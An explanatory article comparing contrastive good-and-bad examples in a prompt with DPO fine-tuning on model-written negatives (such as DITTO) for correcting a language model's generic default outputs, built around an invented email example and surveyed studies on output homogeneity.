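# Correcting a language model's default outputs with labelled good and bad examples: prompting compared with fine-tuning

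## Default outputs and two ways to correct them

A language model generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its default output is what it tends to write when the prompt (the text the user supplies) doesn't ask for a particular style or approach. For example, when a user asks only for an email, a joke or a summary, the model tends to give much the same answer every time.

A language model's default outputs are usually competent but often generic. Many people who dislike them can recognise what they want but can't write a rule for it. They can use examples to correct the model in two ways. The first is to put labelled good and bad answers to the same request in the prompt, sometimes with a sentence explaining why the good one is better. The second is to fine-tune the model to favour the good answers over bad ones that it wrote itself. The two methods use nearly the same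 examples but rest on different assumptions about what a model can learn from them.

### How alike the answers are

The simplest way to measure default outputs is to ask for single words. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, put 96 requests such as "Name a tree" to 105 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1, eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees and "hammer" 95% of the tools. Asked to "Pick a word", the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. People's answers were more varied in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had human figures. Word frequency does not explain the favourites, since "potato" is a more common word than "carrot" but accounted for only 4 of 828 vegetables. When models did not give the favourite, they mostly gave the same second choice. Mustard, for example, made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. Ruling out a default may therefore just replace it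 with another, although forbidding the favourite in the prompt would be a different test.

Longer answers are harder to compare. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and collected 50 answers to each from every model, with 25 models in the main analysis. It converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored the similarity of pairs of answers, with a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models was between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river. Two models of the Qwen family gave the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

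Those scores overstate how similar the ideas are, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, which raises their similarity even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the original answers and picked out pairs with plainly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues had counted scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller.

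The original study had no human comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) added one, using 23 open-weight models and volunteers who had answered the same requests in 13 languages. Similarity averaged 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between different models and 0.657 between different people. The fair comparison is between the last two figures, which differ by 0.093. This gap appeared in every language except Basque.

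Models also resemble each other more in what they write about than in how they phrase it. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 recent models on 25 features of their answers. A score of 1 means that answers from two different models are as alike as two answers from the same model, and 0 means that they are no more alike than answers drawn at random. Overall meaning scored 0.905. Openings scored only 0.115 and closings 0.101, which suggests that a stock greeting is largely specific to one model. Between 2024 and 2026, each model's own answers became more repetitive, while openings and closings came to differ more between models.

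### Where default outputs come from

Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large collection, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further to change its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers to requests. Preference optimisation usually follows, and raises the probability of answers that raters preferred relative to those they did not. The common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

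Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the narrowing to the raters. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, the reward that training pursues has two parts:

reward(x, y) = usefulness(x, y) + α · log p(y | x) + noise

Here x is the request, y is an answer, and p(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives to that answer, used as a measure of its typicality. A positive α means that raters favour typicality itself. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct. The same raters tended to call the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from one base model and 0.65 using those from another.

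The second step is algebra. Preference training maximises the reward while a penalty, of strength β, holds the model near its starting point. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

p(y | x)^γ · exp(usefulness(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

When several answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the first matters. Suppose two jokes about coffee are equally good, and the base model produces one twice as often as the other. With γ at 3, the trained model produces it eight times as often. A mild bias toward familiar answers becomes a nearly fixed output, especially for requests with many good answers.

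The derivation is sound, but the evidence for its premise is weaker. Two equally correct answers may still differ in clarity, and the more typical one may really be more helpful. The estimate of α also comes from the average probability per word-piece, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The estimate therefore supports the sign of the effect but gives little information about the size of γ.

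Another account places the loss of diversity earlier in training. Zhang and colleagues found that a diversity score for Tülu 3 70B, which has public checkpoints from each stage of training, fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after DPO. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, examined Tülu 3 and another open family, OLMo 3, and found most of the sameness already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on raters' preferences. They also tested base models. Llama 3.1 8B gave varied answers when asked to complete a metaphor about time, but when the same text was preceded by "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river.

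The same researchers tried to plant new defaults. They fine-tuned the base model on about a thousand examples, including one metaphor for each of five topics. When the planted metaphor used the comparison the model already favoured, that comparison rose to 48–92% of its answers. When they planted "time is a sandwich", the model kept comparing time to a river. An implausible metaphor for time took hold only when the training data included five to seven copies of it. The test was narrow, covering one base model and five topics, but the result matters for anyone trying to correct a default with a handful of examples.

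The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In the formula, raters' taste amplifies preferences that the base model already has but cannot create new ones. How much each stage reduces diversity appears to depend on the training data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of Olmo 3 through the same stages with different data. Supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity in one version and 38% in the other; DPO then removed a further 4% and 23%. Fine-tuning does not always reduce diversity, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes training that moved models closer to the variety of the target text, whether they began with too little variety or too much.

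It is less clear why models from different companies agree. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists overlapping web text, similar designs and similar training procedures as the likely reasons. Jiang and colleagues add that some models may have learned from other models' output, but they do not settle on a cause.

A model can give answers other than its default. In *Verbalized Sampling*, asking for five answers together with their probabilities raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Tests on Llama 8B and GPT-4o in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) suggest that asking for many answers without probabilities may work as well. But most users want one suitable answer, such as an email they can send, rather than a variety.

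### One email, as a prompt and as a training record

Take an invented case. Sam needs sales figures from a colleague, Dana, and asks a model to write the message. The model returns its stock reply. Sam writes the email that should have come back, adds a sentence on the difference, and puts all of it into the prompt for the next request:

```
Request: Write to my colleague Dana. I need the September sales
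figures by Thursday noon, because the board papers go to the printer
that afternoon. If the regional split isn't ready, the total will do.
```

Low-rated email: Hi Dana, I hope this email finds you well! I'm
reaching out to request the September sales figures, including the
regional split, by Thursday noon so that we can finalise the board
papers. Please don't hesitate to reach out with any questions. Thank
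you so much for your help! Best regards, Sam

Top-rated email: Dana, if all you have by Thursday noon is the
September total, send me that. The regional split can wait. The
printer can't, and it gets the board papers that afternoon. Sam

The top-rated email is rated higher because it starts with the least that Dana has to do, while the low-rated one requests everything without mentioning that the total is enough.

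New request: Write to my colleague Tom. The client has moved Friday's
call to nine. Tom only has to join for the budget.

Top-rated email:
```

The two emails form a contrastive pair, which is a good and a bad answer to the same request, each with its label. The bad one is the negative example. It contains no error, and many offices would send it, but Sam prefers the other one. The sentence after "Why" is the explanation, which either a person or a model can write. Few-shot prompting, which puts a few examples in the prompt, normally uses only good ones. Gao and Das (2024) tested prompts with both good and bad examples in *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, and the labels here follow theirs. If the email to Tom comes out more like Sam's, that is in-context learning, because the examples changed the model's behaviour but not its weights. If the next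 prompt leaves out the examples, the old greeting returns.

For fine-tuning, the same material takes another form:

```
{
  "request":      "Write to my colleague Dana. I need the ...",
  "preferred":    "Dana, if all you have by Thursday noon is ...",
  "dispreferred": "Hi Dana, I hope this email finds you well! ..."
}
```

A method such as DPO uses many records of this kind to adjust the model's weights, so the change lasts from one prompt to the next. Sam has to write only the preferred email. The dispreferred one is a synthetic negative, a bad example generated by a model, in this case the model being corrected. The model can easily produce more of these, and DITTO, a training method built on this idea, ranks a user's few demonstrations above whatever the model writes. The standard record has no field for an explanation, so the training can convey Sam's reason only through the contrast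 between the two emails.

### Three kinds of correction

Sam's email differs from the stock reply in several ways, and they are unlikely to be equally easy to teach.

The smallest correction is removing a surface habit. "I hope this email finds you well" is a fixed phrase in a fixed place, so a one-line instruction can name it. Qiu and colleagues found that openings and closings vary greatly from model to model, so a list of phrases to avoid that suits one model may miss another's habits.

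Writing in a particular person's voice requires more. Sam's sentences are short, and the line about the printer is slightly dry. That manner doesn't come from any single phrase, and a description like "brisk, a little wry" would fit thousands of other people. Examples seem the natural way to convey it.

Changing what the model judges worth saying is a deeper correction. The request stated that the total would do, which is the fact most useful to Dana. Sam's email opens with it, but the stock reply left it out. Even without its pleasantries, the stock reply would ask for the wrong thing. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, offer some evidence that this judgement is separate from surface features. They compared the sentences that models picked out of texts with the sentences that readers picked. With depth and length held fixed, none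 of eleven surface features distinguished the two sets, although the sentences themselves differed. Models agreed with one another more than readers did (a median of 0.093 against 0.040), but no model agreed with readers detectably more than another reader would. A model's sense of what matters may be no further from Sam's than a colleague's is, but it still differs from Sam's. Trying another model might change it a little or a lot, since agreement between models was uneven. Of the 153 pairs, 99 agreed clearly more than readers do, and 28 agreed less.

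### Where the positions part

People who favour labelled pairs in the prompt assume that the model can identify what separates the two emails. This requires discrimination, the ability to sort unseen answers into good and bad as the user would. A model might have this ability and still write the stock email, or it might copy Sam's short sentences without being able to make the judgement behind them. The explanation might identify the important difference or only repeat what the pair already shows, and a model that writes its own explanation may get the reason wrong.

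Advocates of fine-tuning doubt that a page of examples in a prompt can outweigh a preference the model learned in training. They often support this claim with a win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which a judge prefers one method's output. But fine-tuning on a record that prefers Sam's email to the stock one only lowers the stock email's probability relative to Sam's. The model might learn to open with what Dana needs, or it might learn only to leave out "I hope this email finds you well."

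A third group would leave the bad email out of the prompt. A model continues the kind of text it is given, and the bad email is a fluent example of the text Sam wants to get rid of.

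## The case for labelled examples in the prompt

People who put labelled pairs in a prompt hold that the model can already write the email Sam wants, but writes the stock one because Sam's request fits many possible emails. A contrastive pair can show which kind Sam wants where a description can't, because it contains two emails that both meet the request and marks the one Sam would send.

Some direct evidence supports the claim that the ability is already there. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared the base model Llama-2-7B with the chat model fine-tuned from it. They had the chat model answer 1,000 requests. For each word-piece in its answers, they gave the base model the preceding text and checked how it ranked the chat model's choice. The base model ranked that choice first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The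 exceptions were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and the two models differed most near the start of an answer.

Fine-tuning changed the style of the answers more than their substance. If the opening words set the style of the rest, a prompt might set it too. But the figures overstate what the base model would do alone, because at every position it was continuing text that the chat model had written. They also describe the change from a base model to a chat model, whereas Sam wants to change a chat model's style to Sam's own.

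### Examples as evidence

One explanation of why examples change a model's output treats them as evidence about which behaviour the prompt calls for. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put this Bayesian account into a form that allows calculation. With two possible behaviours, the wanted one and the default, it runs:

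log odds(wanted, given the examples) = log odds(wanted) + evidence from example 1 + evidence from example 2 + …

evidence from an example = log [ p(example | wanted) / p(example | default) ]

The first term on the right is the prior, which measures how strongly the model tends toward the wanted behaviour before it receives any examples. Each later term measures how much more likely an example is under the wanted behaviour than under the default.

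Suppose that, without examples, the model writes in Sam's manner once in 100 attempts, and that Sam's email to Dana is 20 times as likely under the wanted behaviour as under the default. The prior odds are 1 to 99, and their natural logarithm is −4.6. Including the email in the prompt adds log 20, or 3.0, which raises the log odds to −1.6, a probability of 17%. A second example of the same strength raises them to 1.4, a probability of 80%.

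Suppose the second example had been a one-line reply, "Thanks, Dana, that's all I need." The model's stock reply would be much the same, so the example is equally likely under either behaviour and, though a perfectly good email, carries no information about what Sam wants changed. The ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the probability stays at 17%.

A labelled bad email can add evidence in the same way. If "top-rated" meant the stock manner, Sam probably wouldn't have labelled the stock email low-rated, so that label is evidence against the default. A bad email can also rule out a misreading. Sam's email to Dana is short and opens with the least that Dana has to do, but the model might pick up only the brevity. Suppose brevity starts out as the more likely reading, by 4 to 1. Both readings fit the good email and the low rating of the longer stock email, so these two examples leave the odds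 at 4 to 1. Then Sam adds a short email that asks for everything and labels it low-rated. If that label is nine times as likely when the opening is what matters, the odds become 9 to 4 in favour of the opening. On this reasoning, the most useful bad example resembles the good one in everything except the point at issue.

Bigelow and colleagues used only examples that displayed the wanted behaviour, so the extension to bad examples is an inference. Following earlier work, they also gave later examples less weight. In their formula, N equally good examples contribute γ·N^(1−α) in total, where γ is the strength of the first example and α sets how fast the returns diminish. The table below continues Sam's case, with γ at 3.0 and an invented α of 0.5.

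| Good examples in the prompt | Probability of Sam's manner, if evidence adds up in full | Probability, if returns diminish |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 80% | 41% |
| 3 | 99% | 64% |
| 4 | over 99% | 80% |

The wanted behaviour becomes more likely than the default when the evidence outweighs the prior. If b is the prior log odds, this happens at N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)). In the last column, it takes three examples. If the default were stronger, and Sam's manner appeared only once in 10,000 attempts, it would take ten. A prompt with five examples might then look useless, even though adding more would work.

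Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two other models of similar size, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. Each example was a yes-or-no question about whether the model would say a certain thing, paired with the answer a particular character, such as a narcissist, would give. As the number of examples grew, the probability of an in-character answer rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities on data not used to fit it. Adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations shifted the whole curve, much as changing the prior would.

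That is a close fit, but the task was much simpler than Sam's. A yes-or-no answer either matches the character or doesn't, whereas an email can depart from the default in some ways and follow it in others. The formula is more useful for choosing examples than for calculating how many Sam needs.

### One pair against two good examples

In *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, Gao and Das tested pairs of good and bad examples on tasks where a correct answer can still be unwelcome. They used GPT-3, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) and GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced.

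Two of Gao and Das's datasets recorded which replies people liked. One used cooking questions from StackExchange and the other used questions from the Reddit forum NoStupidQuestions, with 500 test cases from each. The reply with the most votes served as the good example, though Gao and Das acknowledge that votes measure popularity and depend partly on when someone posted a reply. For three more datasets, ChatGPT wrote cooking answers in opposed styles: funny or serious, concise or detailed, British or American. The last task was to write sentences that contained five given words.

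For the forums, Gao and Das used two kinds of bad example: the human reply with the fewest votes, or the answer the model gave when it had no examples. For the five-word task, the bad examples were sentences from the model that failed a program's check.

They then compared three forms of prompt. The first contained the labelled pair. The second replaced the pair with an instruction, which the model had written by summarising what distinguished the good answer from the bad one. The third contained both. Since a pair includes two answers, the fair comparison is with two ordinary good examples, which take up a similar amount of space.

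On Reddit questions, two measures did not depend on similarity to the top-voted reply. GPT-4 scored the answers as a judge, and so did DialogRPT, an older model trained to predict which Reddit replies get upvotes. These are the scores when the model had written its own bad examples:

| Prompt | ChatGPT, judged by GPT-4 | GPT-4, judged by GPT-4 | ChatGPT, judged by DialogRPT | GPT-4, judged by DialogRPT |
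|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.531 | 0.580 | 0.602 | 0.657 |
| Two good examples | 0.583 | 0.590 | 0.645 | 0.656 |
| One pair | 0.659 | 0.671 | 0.663 | 0.665 |
| Derived instruction | 0.642 | 0.672 | 0.645 | 0.660 |
| Pair and instruction | 0.701 | 0.670 | 0.663 | 0.665 |

ChatGPT's judged score rose from 0.583 with two good examples to about 0.70 with a pair (one good and one bad example) and an instruction. GPT-4 gained less, and adding the instruction to the pair did not improve its score. On the five-word task, the pair and instruction raised ChatGPT's success rate from 81.0% to 87.2% and GPT-4's from 90.0% to 94.3%.

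Bad examples written by the model worked about as well as low-rated human replies. ChatGPT's best judged score on Reddit was 0.701 with model-written negatives and 0.690 with human ones. Gao and Das suggest that one reason is that people vote replies down for faults such as rudeness or advertising, which chat models almost never show anyway. The model's own answer is fluent and relevant, but it lacks the feeling, detail and examples that make readers prefer another.

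This explanation agrees with the Bayesian account. We would expect a rude reply to get a low rating whether the prompt calls for the model's usual manner or for something livelier, so that rating barely changes the odds between the two. A low rating for a reply in the usual manner shifts the odds a lot towards something livelier.

But if rude replies carry so little information, the pairs with low-rated human replies should have done clearly worse, and they didn't. Perhaps many of those replies were dull rather than rude, or some of the gain did not come from the bad examples.

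### How much of the gain comes from the pair

The contrastive prompts for the chat models included bad answers and also an instruction to provide a "top-rated" answer. The ordinary prompts presented good replies as earlier turns in a conversation, without that label. Asking for a top-rated answer might improve the output by itself. A prompt with labelled good examples and no bad ones would separate the two effects, but Gao and Das do not report one.

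Using GPT-4 as the judge is a further problem, because it had received good and bad examples of the same kind to guide its scoring. An answer shaped by such pairs could match its standard without pleasing readers any better. Its scores also had a correlation of only 0.58 with human ratings on Reddit. DialogRPT received no pairs, and its scores showed a smaller gain. Since the two scales differ, the gains are best compared within each scale. Replacing two good examples with a good-bad pair and an instruction raised ChatGPT's GPT-4 score about twice as much as adding the two good examples had, but raised its DialogRPT score less than half as much as adding them had.

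Some of the similarity gains are tiny. On StackExchange, ChatGPT's BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to the top-voted reply, rose from 0.839 to about 0.845. Two good examples had not changed the score, so pairing a good example with a bad one had some effect, but few readers would notice a difference that small. The gains were larger on the style datasets. On the one with concise or detailed answers, ChatGPT rose from 0.884 to 0.915. But GPT-3 scored at most 0.910 on that dataset when it had only the pair, below the 0.916 it had reached with one good example.

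Gao and Das report 27 significance tests on the forums and the five-word task. All favoured the pair with its instruction over two good examples, with p-values between 0.018 and 0.049. No single comparison is strong, and they overlap too much to count as 27 separate confirmations. The five-word task is the cleanest measurement because a program did the scoring, but its rule fits in one sentence and doesn't need examples to convey it. The results support a modest benefit from pairs on these models, probably much smaller than the jump from 0.583 to 0.70.

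### Which bad examples help

Tests on reasoning problems have given mixed results. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo four solved problems, each with a correct and an incorrect line of reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, rose to 79.0%, from 69.2% with correct reasoning alone. It also rose by 4 to 16 percentage points on the six other datasets.

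Yet the incorrect reasoning was nonsense that a program had made by shuffling the numbers and names in the correct version, which produces mistakes unlike any that the model would make. In a preliminary test, Chia and colleagues tried five kinds of faulty reasoning, including reasoning about a different problem, and every kind raised accuracy. Such examples seem unlikely to have shown the model which errors to avoid.

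Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success*, also tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, using mistakes the model had made itself. They compared a prompt containing one correct and one incorrect solution with a prompt containing two correct ones. Including the incorrect solution left accuracy unchanged on three datasets and lowered it on the other four. However, the correct and incorrect solutions were for different problems, so they did not form a contrastive pair and differed in more than correctness.

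Their figures also give reason to doubt the earlier gain. On GSM8K the model scored 78.3% with no examples, 73.1% with two correct solutions to similar problems, and 71.7% with one correct and one incorrect solution. If the model versions were comparable, the 79.0% that Chia and colleagues reached with contrastive examples is about the same as the score with no examples, and the bad examples may only have reversed a drop in accuracy that the good ones caused.

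Liang and colleagues had more success when they used the model's mistakes to choose good examples. For each new problem, they found a similar one the model had got wrong, then a correctly solved problem close to that one, which they put in the prompt. Combined with one ordinary example similar to the new problem, this raised accuracy on the arithmetic dataset SVAMP from 81.8% to 83.7%.

*The Value of Being Wrong* (Zhao and Yu, 2026) develops this idea for newer models that take both images and text. Zhao and Yu first recorded the questions that a model answered incorrectly. When the model guessed the answer to a new question, their method, SMILE, looked for earlier questions that had drawn a similar wrong guess and put them in the prompt with their correct answers. The prompt left out the wrong answers, so SMILE doesn't test labelled bad examples, although Zhao and Yu call these cases "hard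 negatives".

SMILE tests whether examples help more when they contradict the model's current default. On OK-VQA, a set of questions about pictures that require outside knowledge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 33.3% correctly without examples and 43.2% with examples chosen for similar images. Adding randomly chosen past mistakes barely changed the score, at 42.9%, but adding past mistakes that matched the model's current guess raised it to 47.8%. This fits the Bayesian account, in which an example that the default handles just as well adds no evidence. On bird photographs, the matched mistakes added only 1.4 points to the 81.2% reached with similar-image examples.

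Mistakes collected from one model also worked for others, and results changed by no more than 2 points in either direction. Zhao and Yu concede that their method needs an informative first guess. If the guess is unrelated to the right answer, they say, the model may lack the knowledge and may need fine-tuning.

Summarisation is closer to Sam's problem, since a sentence can have several acceptable summaries, with one better than the rest. In *ConRAS*, Do, Han and colleagues (2026) built each example from a sentence, a reference summary and three summaries by a small model. They listed the reference first and stated that the summaries ran from best to worst. Sixteen of these sets contain as many summaries as 64 ordinary examples, but they did better. With Llama-3.1-8B, the sets scored 65.9 and the ordinary examples 61.6 on ROUGE-2, which measures how many pairs of adjacent words an output shares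 with the reference.

Human raters agreed with the measurement. On a scale from 1 to 3, they gave summaries from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model 2.80 for informativeness, compared with 2.50 for the best alternative method. Bad summaries that were close to the reference helped more than distant ones, which fits the reasoning about Sam's short but badly ordered email. Removing the statement about the order eliminated much of the benefit, so the benefit did not come from the bad summaries alone.

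Llama-3.1-70B showed the effect, but Qwen3-4B gained little or nothing in the main comparison. The task was also more regular than writing in someone's voice. In the dataset behind most of these figures, a program had produced the reference summaries from headlines and opening sentences, so the examples showed a fixed way of shortening text. Do and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that fluent answers that are merely less preferred can be useful in a prompt, but weaker evidence that they can convey a personal style.

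### Whether a few examples are enough

Some advocates of prompting have proposed that a few examples can replace fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues put three fixed question-and-answer examples and a short set of rules in front of every request to a base model. Their method, URIAL, uses no bad examples. GPT-4 scored the output from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity and other qualities, while ChatGPT scored safety. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, and its fine-tuned version averaged 4.44. Llama-2-70B with URIAL also scored higher than its fine-tuned version (4.74 to 4.67), but the smaller Llama-2-7B scored lower (4.33 to 4.47).

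The style of the examples mattered a great deal. Plainly written ones gave Llama-2-7B an average score of only 3.18. The three successful examples opened by engaging warmly with the question, used a numbered list where it suited, and ended with a friendly summary, which is close to the manner Sam wants to remove. URIAL therefore shows that a prompt can install a style, but it tested this on base models, which had no trained-in assistant manner to overcome, and the style was the popular one.

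Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, repeated the comparison on more models with MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10. Fine-tuned versions scored higher in most cases. Llama-3-70B averaged 6.40 with URIAL and 8.74 after its developers' fine-tuning, and the base version of GPT-4 averaged 6.50 with URIAL, compared with 8.99 after fine-tuning. On first turns alone, URIAL scored higher for only two models, Llama-2-70B and the first version of Mistral-7B, both of which were in the original study.

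Part of URIAL's success came from always choosing the most likely next token and penalising repetition. With those settings and no examples, a later version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on first turns. URIAL's examples raised the score by 0.39, to 7.00.

First-turn scores rose until the prompt contained 10 to 30 good examples, then levelled off. This need not contradict the Bayesian account. Once a model has switched to the wanted manner, more examples of it make little difference, and the remaining gap in quality may have other causes. Careful selection was more efficient, because adding a single example chosen from 100 candidates raised Llama-3.1-8B from 6.95 to 7.61, which at least matched the best result from adding many random ones. However, Zhao and colleagues chose that example by its effect on MT-Bench, the same test that produced these scores. On a different test, the same selection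 method helped Llama but made Mistral slightly worse.

They also removed the questions from the examples and left only the answers. With three examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.83 without the questions and 6.95 with them, so it mostly learned a manner of answering. With six examples, the difference grew, with scores of 6.98 without the questions and 7.81 with them. The questions matter for Sam because nobody could tell from the email to Dana alone that Sam had put a minor clause of the request first.

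The most direct comparison used the same good examples for prompting and for supervised fine-tuning. For Mistral-7B, prompting and fine-tuning gave nearly equal first-turn scores with up to 50 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match prompting's best score. This evidence suggests that someone with only a handful of good emails could start with a prompt and do about as well as with fine-tuning, or better.

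Prompting, however, did worse than fine-tuning on follow-up questions. All the examples were single exchanges, and adding more of them to the prompt lowered follow-up scores below those of the untouched base model, while fine-tuning on the same examples improved them. When Zhao and colleagues extended URIAL's three examples to two turns each, Llama's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Prompting could therefore teach the longer format, but unlike fine-tuning, it needed examples of that format.

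## The case for fine-tuning on synthetic negatives

In the Bayesian account, fine-tuning changes the model's prior, while examples in a prompt only add evidence to it. If the prior is low enough, a few examples can't outweigh it.

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) argues that training on the combined preferences of many raters has made chat models' default style so strong that few-shot prompting "cannot undo" it, so anyone who wants a model to write in a personal style has to change its weights. Preference optimisation normally takes thousands of labelled pairs, which is more emails than Sam will label. The paper's method, DITTO, needs fewer than ten texts and has the model write the bad examples.

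### What the DPO loss computes

DITTO uses DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a request x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a dispreferred answer y⁻, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β · log [ p(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − β · log [ p(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x) ] )

Here p is the probability under the model in training, and p_ref is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before training. The first ratio measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become, and the second does the same for the dispreferred one. The difference between their logarithms, multiplied by β, is the margin. σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that a rater would choose y⁺. The loss is the negative logarithm of this number, so it is large when the probability is small, and training adjusts the weights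 to reduce the loss.

In preference training, the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to p_ref(y | x) · exp(reward(x, y) / β), where β is again the strength of the penalty. The ratios come from solving this for the reward, which gives β · log [ p / p_ref ] plus a term that is the same for every answer to the request. That term cancels in the difference between two answers' rewards, so DPO needs no separate model of the rater's preferences.

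This example uses Sam's pair, with β set to 0.1 and invented natural-log probabilities. The stock email starts out far more likely because it is what the model tends to write.

| | Log probability before training | Log probability after some training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam's email | −120 | −110 | +10 |
| Stock email | −40 | −60 | −20 |

Before training, both ratios are 1, so the margin is 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. After training, the margin is 0.1 × 10 − 0.1 × (−20) = 3, σ(3) is 0.953 and the loss is 0.049.

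The loss is now close to zero, but the stock email is still e^50 times as likely as Sam's. DPO measures change relative to the reference model, so the loss on a pair can get close to zero long before the model would write the preferred answer. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out that the good answer doesn't even have to become more likely, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' changes in log-probability.

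Each training step raises the log probability of Sam's email and lowers that of the stock one, with a strength proportional to β · (1 − σ(margin)). Supervised fine-tuning only raises the log probability of Sam's email. As the model moves away from a bad answer, the pair containing that answer has less effect on training. For Sam's pair, 1 − σ(margin) has dropped from 0.5 to 0.047, so the pair now has less than a tenth of its original effect.

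One developer used DPO on open-ended writing because such requests rarely have a single best answer, so learning which of two answers is better suits them more than copying one target (*Index SLM Technical Report*, 2026). The developer built over 100,000 pairs of answers, while Sam has one pair.

### How DITTO makes pairs from seven texts

DITTO begins with brief supervised fine-tuning on the user's texts, which Shaikh and colleagues call demonstrations. Their main experiments used seven per author. They stopped this stage when the training loss neared 1.0, which means the model gives each next word-piece of the author's text a probability of roughly 37%. This brings the model closer to the author's style without making it memorise the texts.

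The model then answers the same seven requests ten times each, and these 70 answers become synthetic negatives. DITTO ranks the author's text above all of them, and nobody checks the pairs. The justification is that the author's own texts define what the author wants, so the model's answers can't be better on average, though an individual answer might still be acceptable.

DPO then adjusts the weights for ten steps, and the changed model answers the requests again to produce new negatives. Over 40 steps, seven texts yield about 280 negatives. DITTO also keeps using the old negatives, in a full ranking: the author's texts first, then the latest model's answers, then those of each earlier version. In the training mix, 70% of pairs compare an author's text with a current answer, and 20% compare it with an older answer. The other 10% rank a newer model answer above an older one, which assumes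 that the model improves from round to round. Shaikh and colleagues found that it usually did, but this isn't guaranteed.

Sam's case shows why repetition might matter. In the first round, the model may still open with "I hope this email finds you well", and training makes that opening less likely. By the third round, it may write a short, dry email that still asks Dana for everything. That email differs from Sam's mainly in what comes first, so the new pair isolates this difference, which the original pair combined with differences in greeting and length.

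### Results with authors and with users

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on 20 authors. Ten were students who had written emails and blog posts, and ten were journalists. They trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B Instruct, a small chat model from 2023, for each author. GPT-4 compared two generated texts with a real one by the author and picked the closer match. When both texts were written by people, GPT-4 identified the right author 82% of the time.

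| Method | Model | Win rate, students | Win rate, journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | Mistral 7B | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Mistral 7B | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| SPIN | Mistral 7B | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| Good examples in the prompt | GPT-4 | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| Good examples in the prompt | Mistral 7B | 46.9% | 40.4% |
| No examples | GPT-4 | 31.9% | 19.4% |
| No examples | Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 18.1% |

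DITTO's win rate averaged 77% over the two groups. Each figure in the table combines a method's results against the other six, so the 77% includes easy wins over models that had no examples. DITTO was the best method for nine of the journalists but only five of the ten students, and among the students its lead over GPT-4 with examples was not statistically significant.

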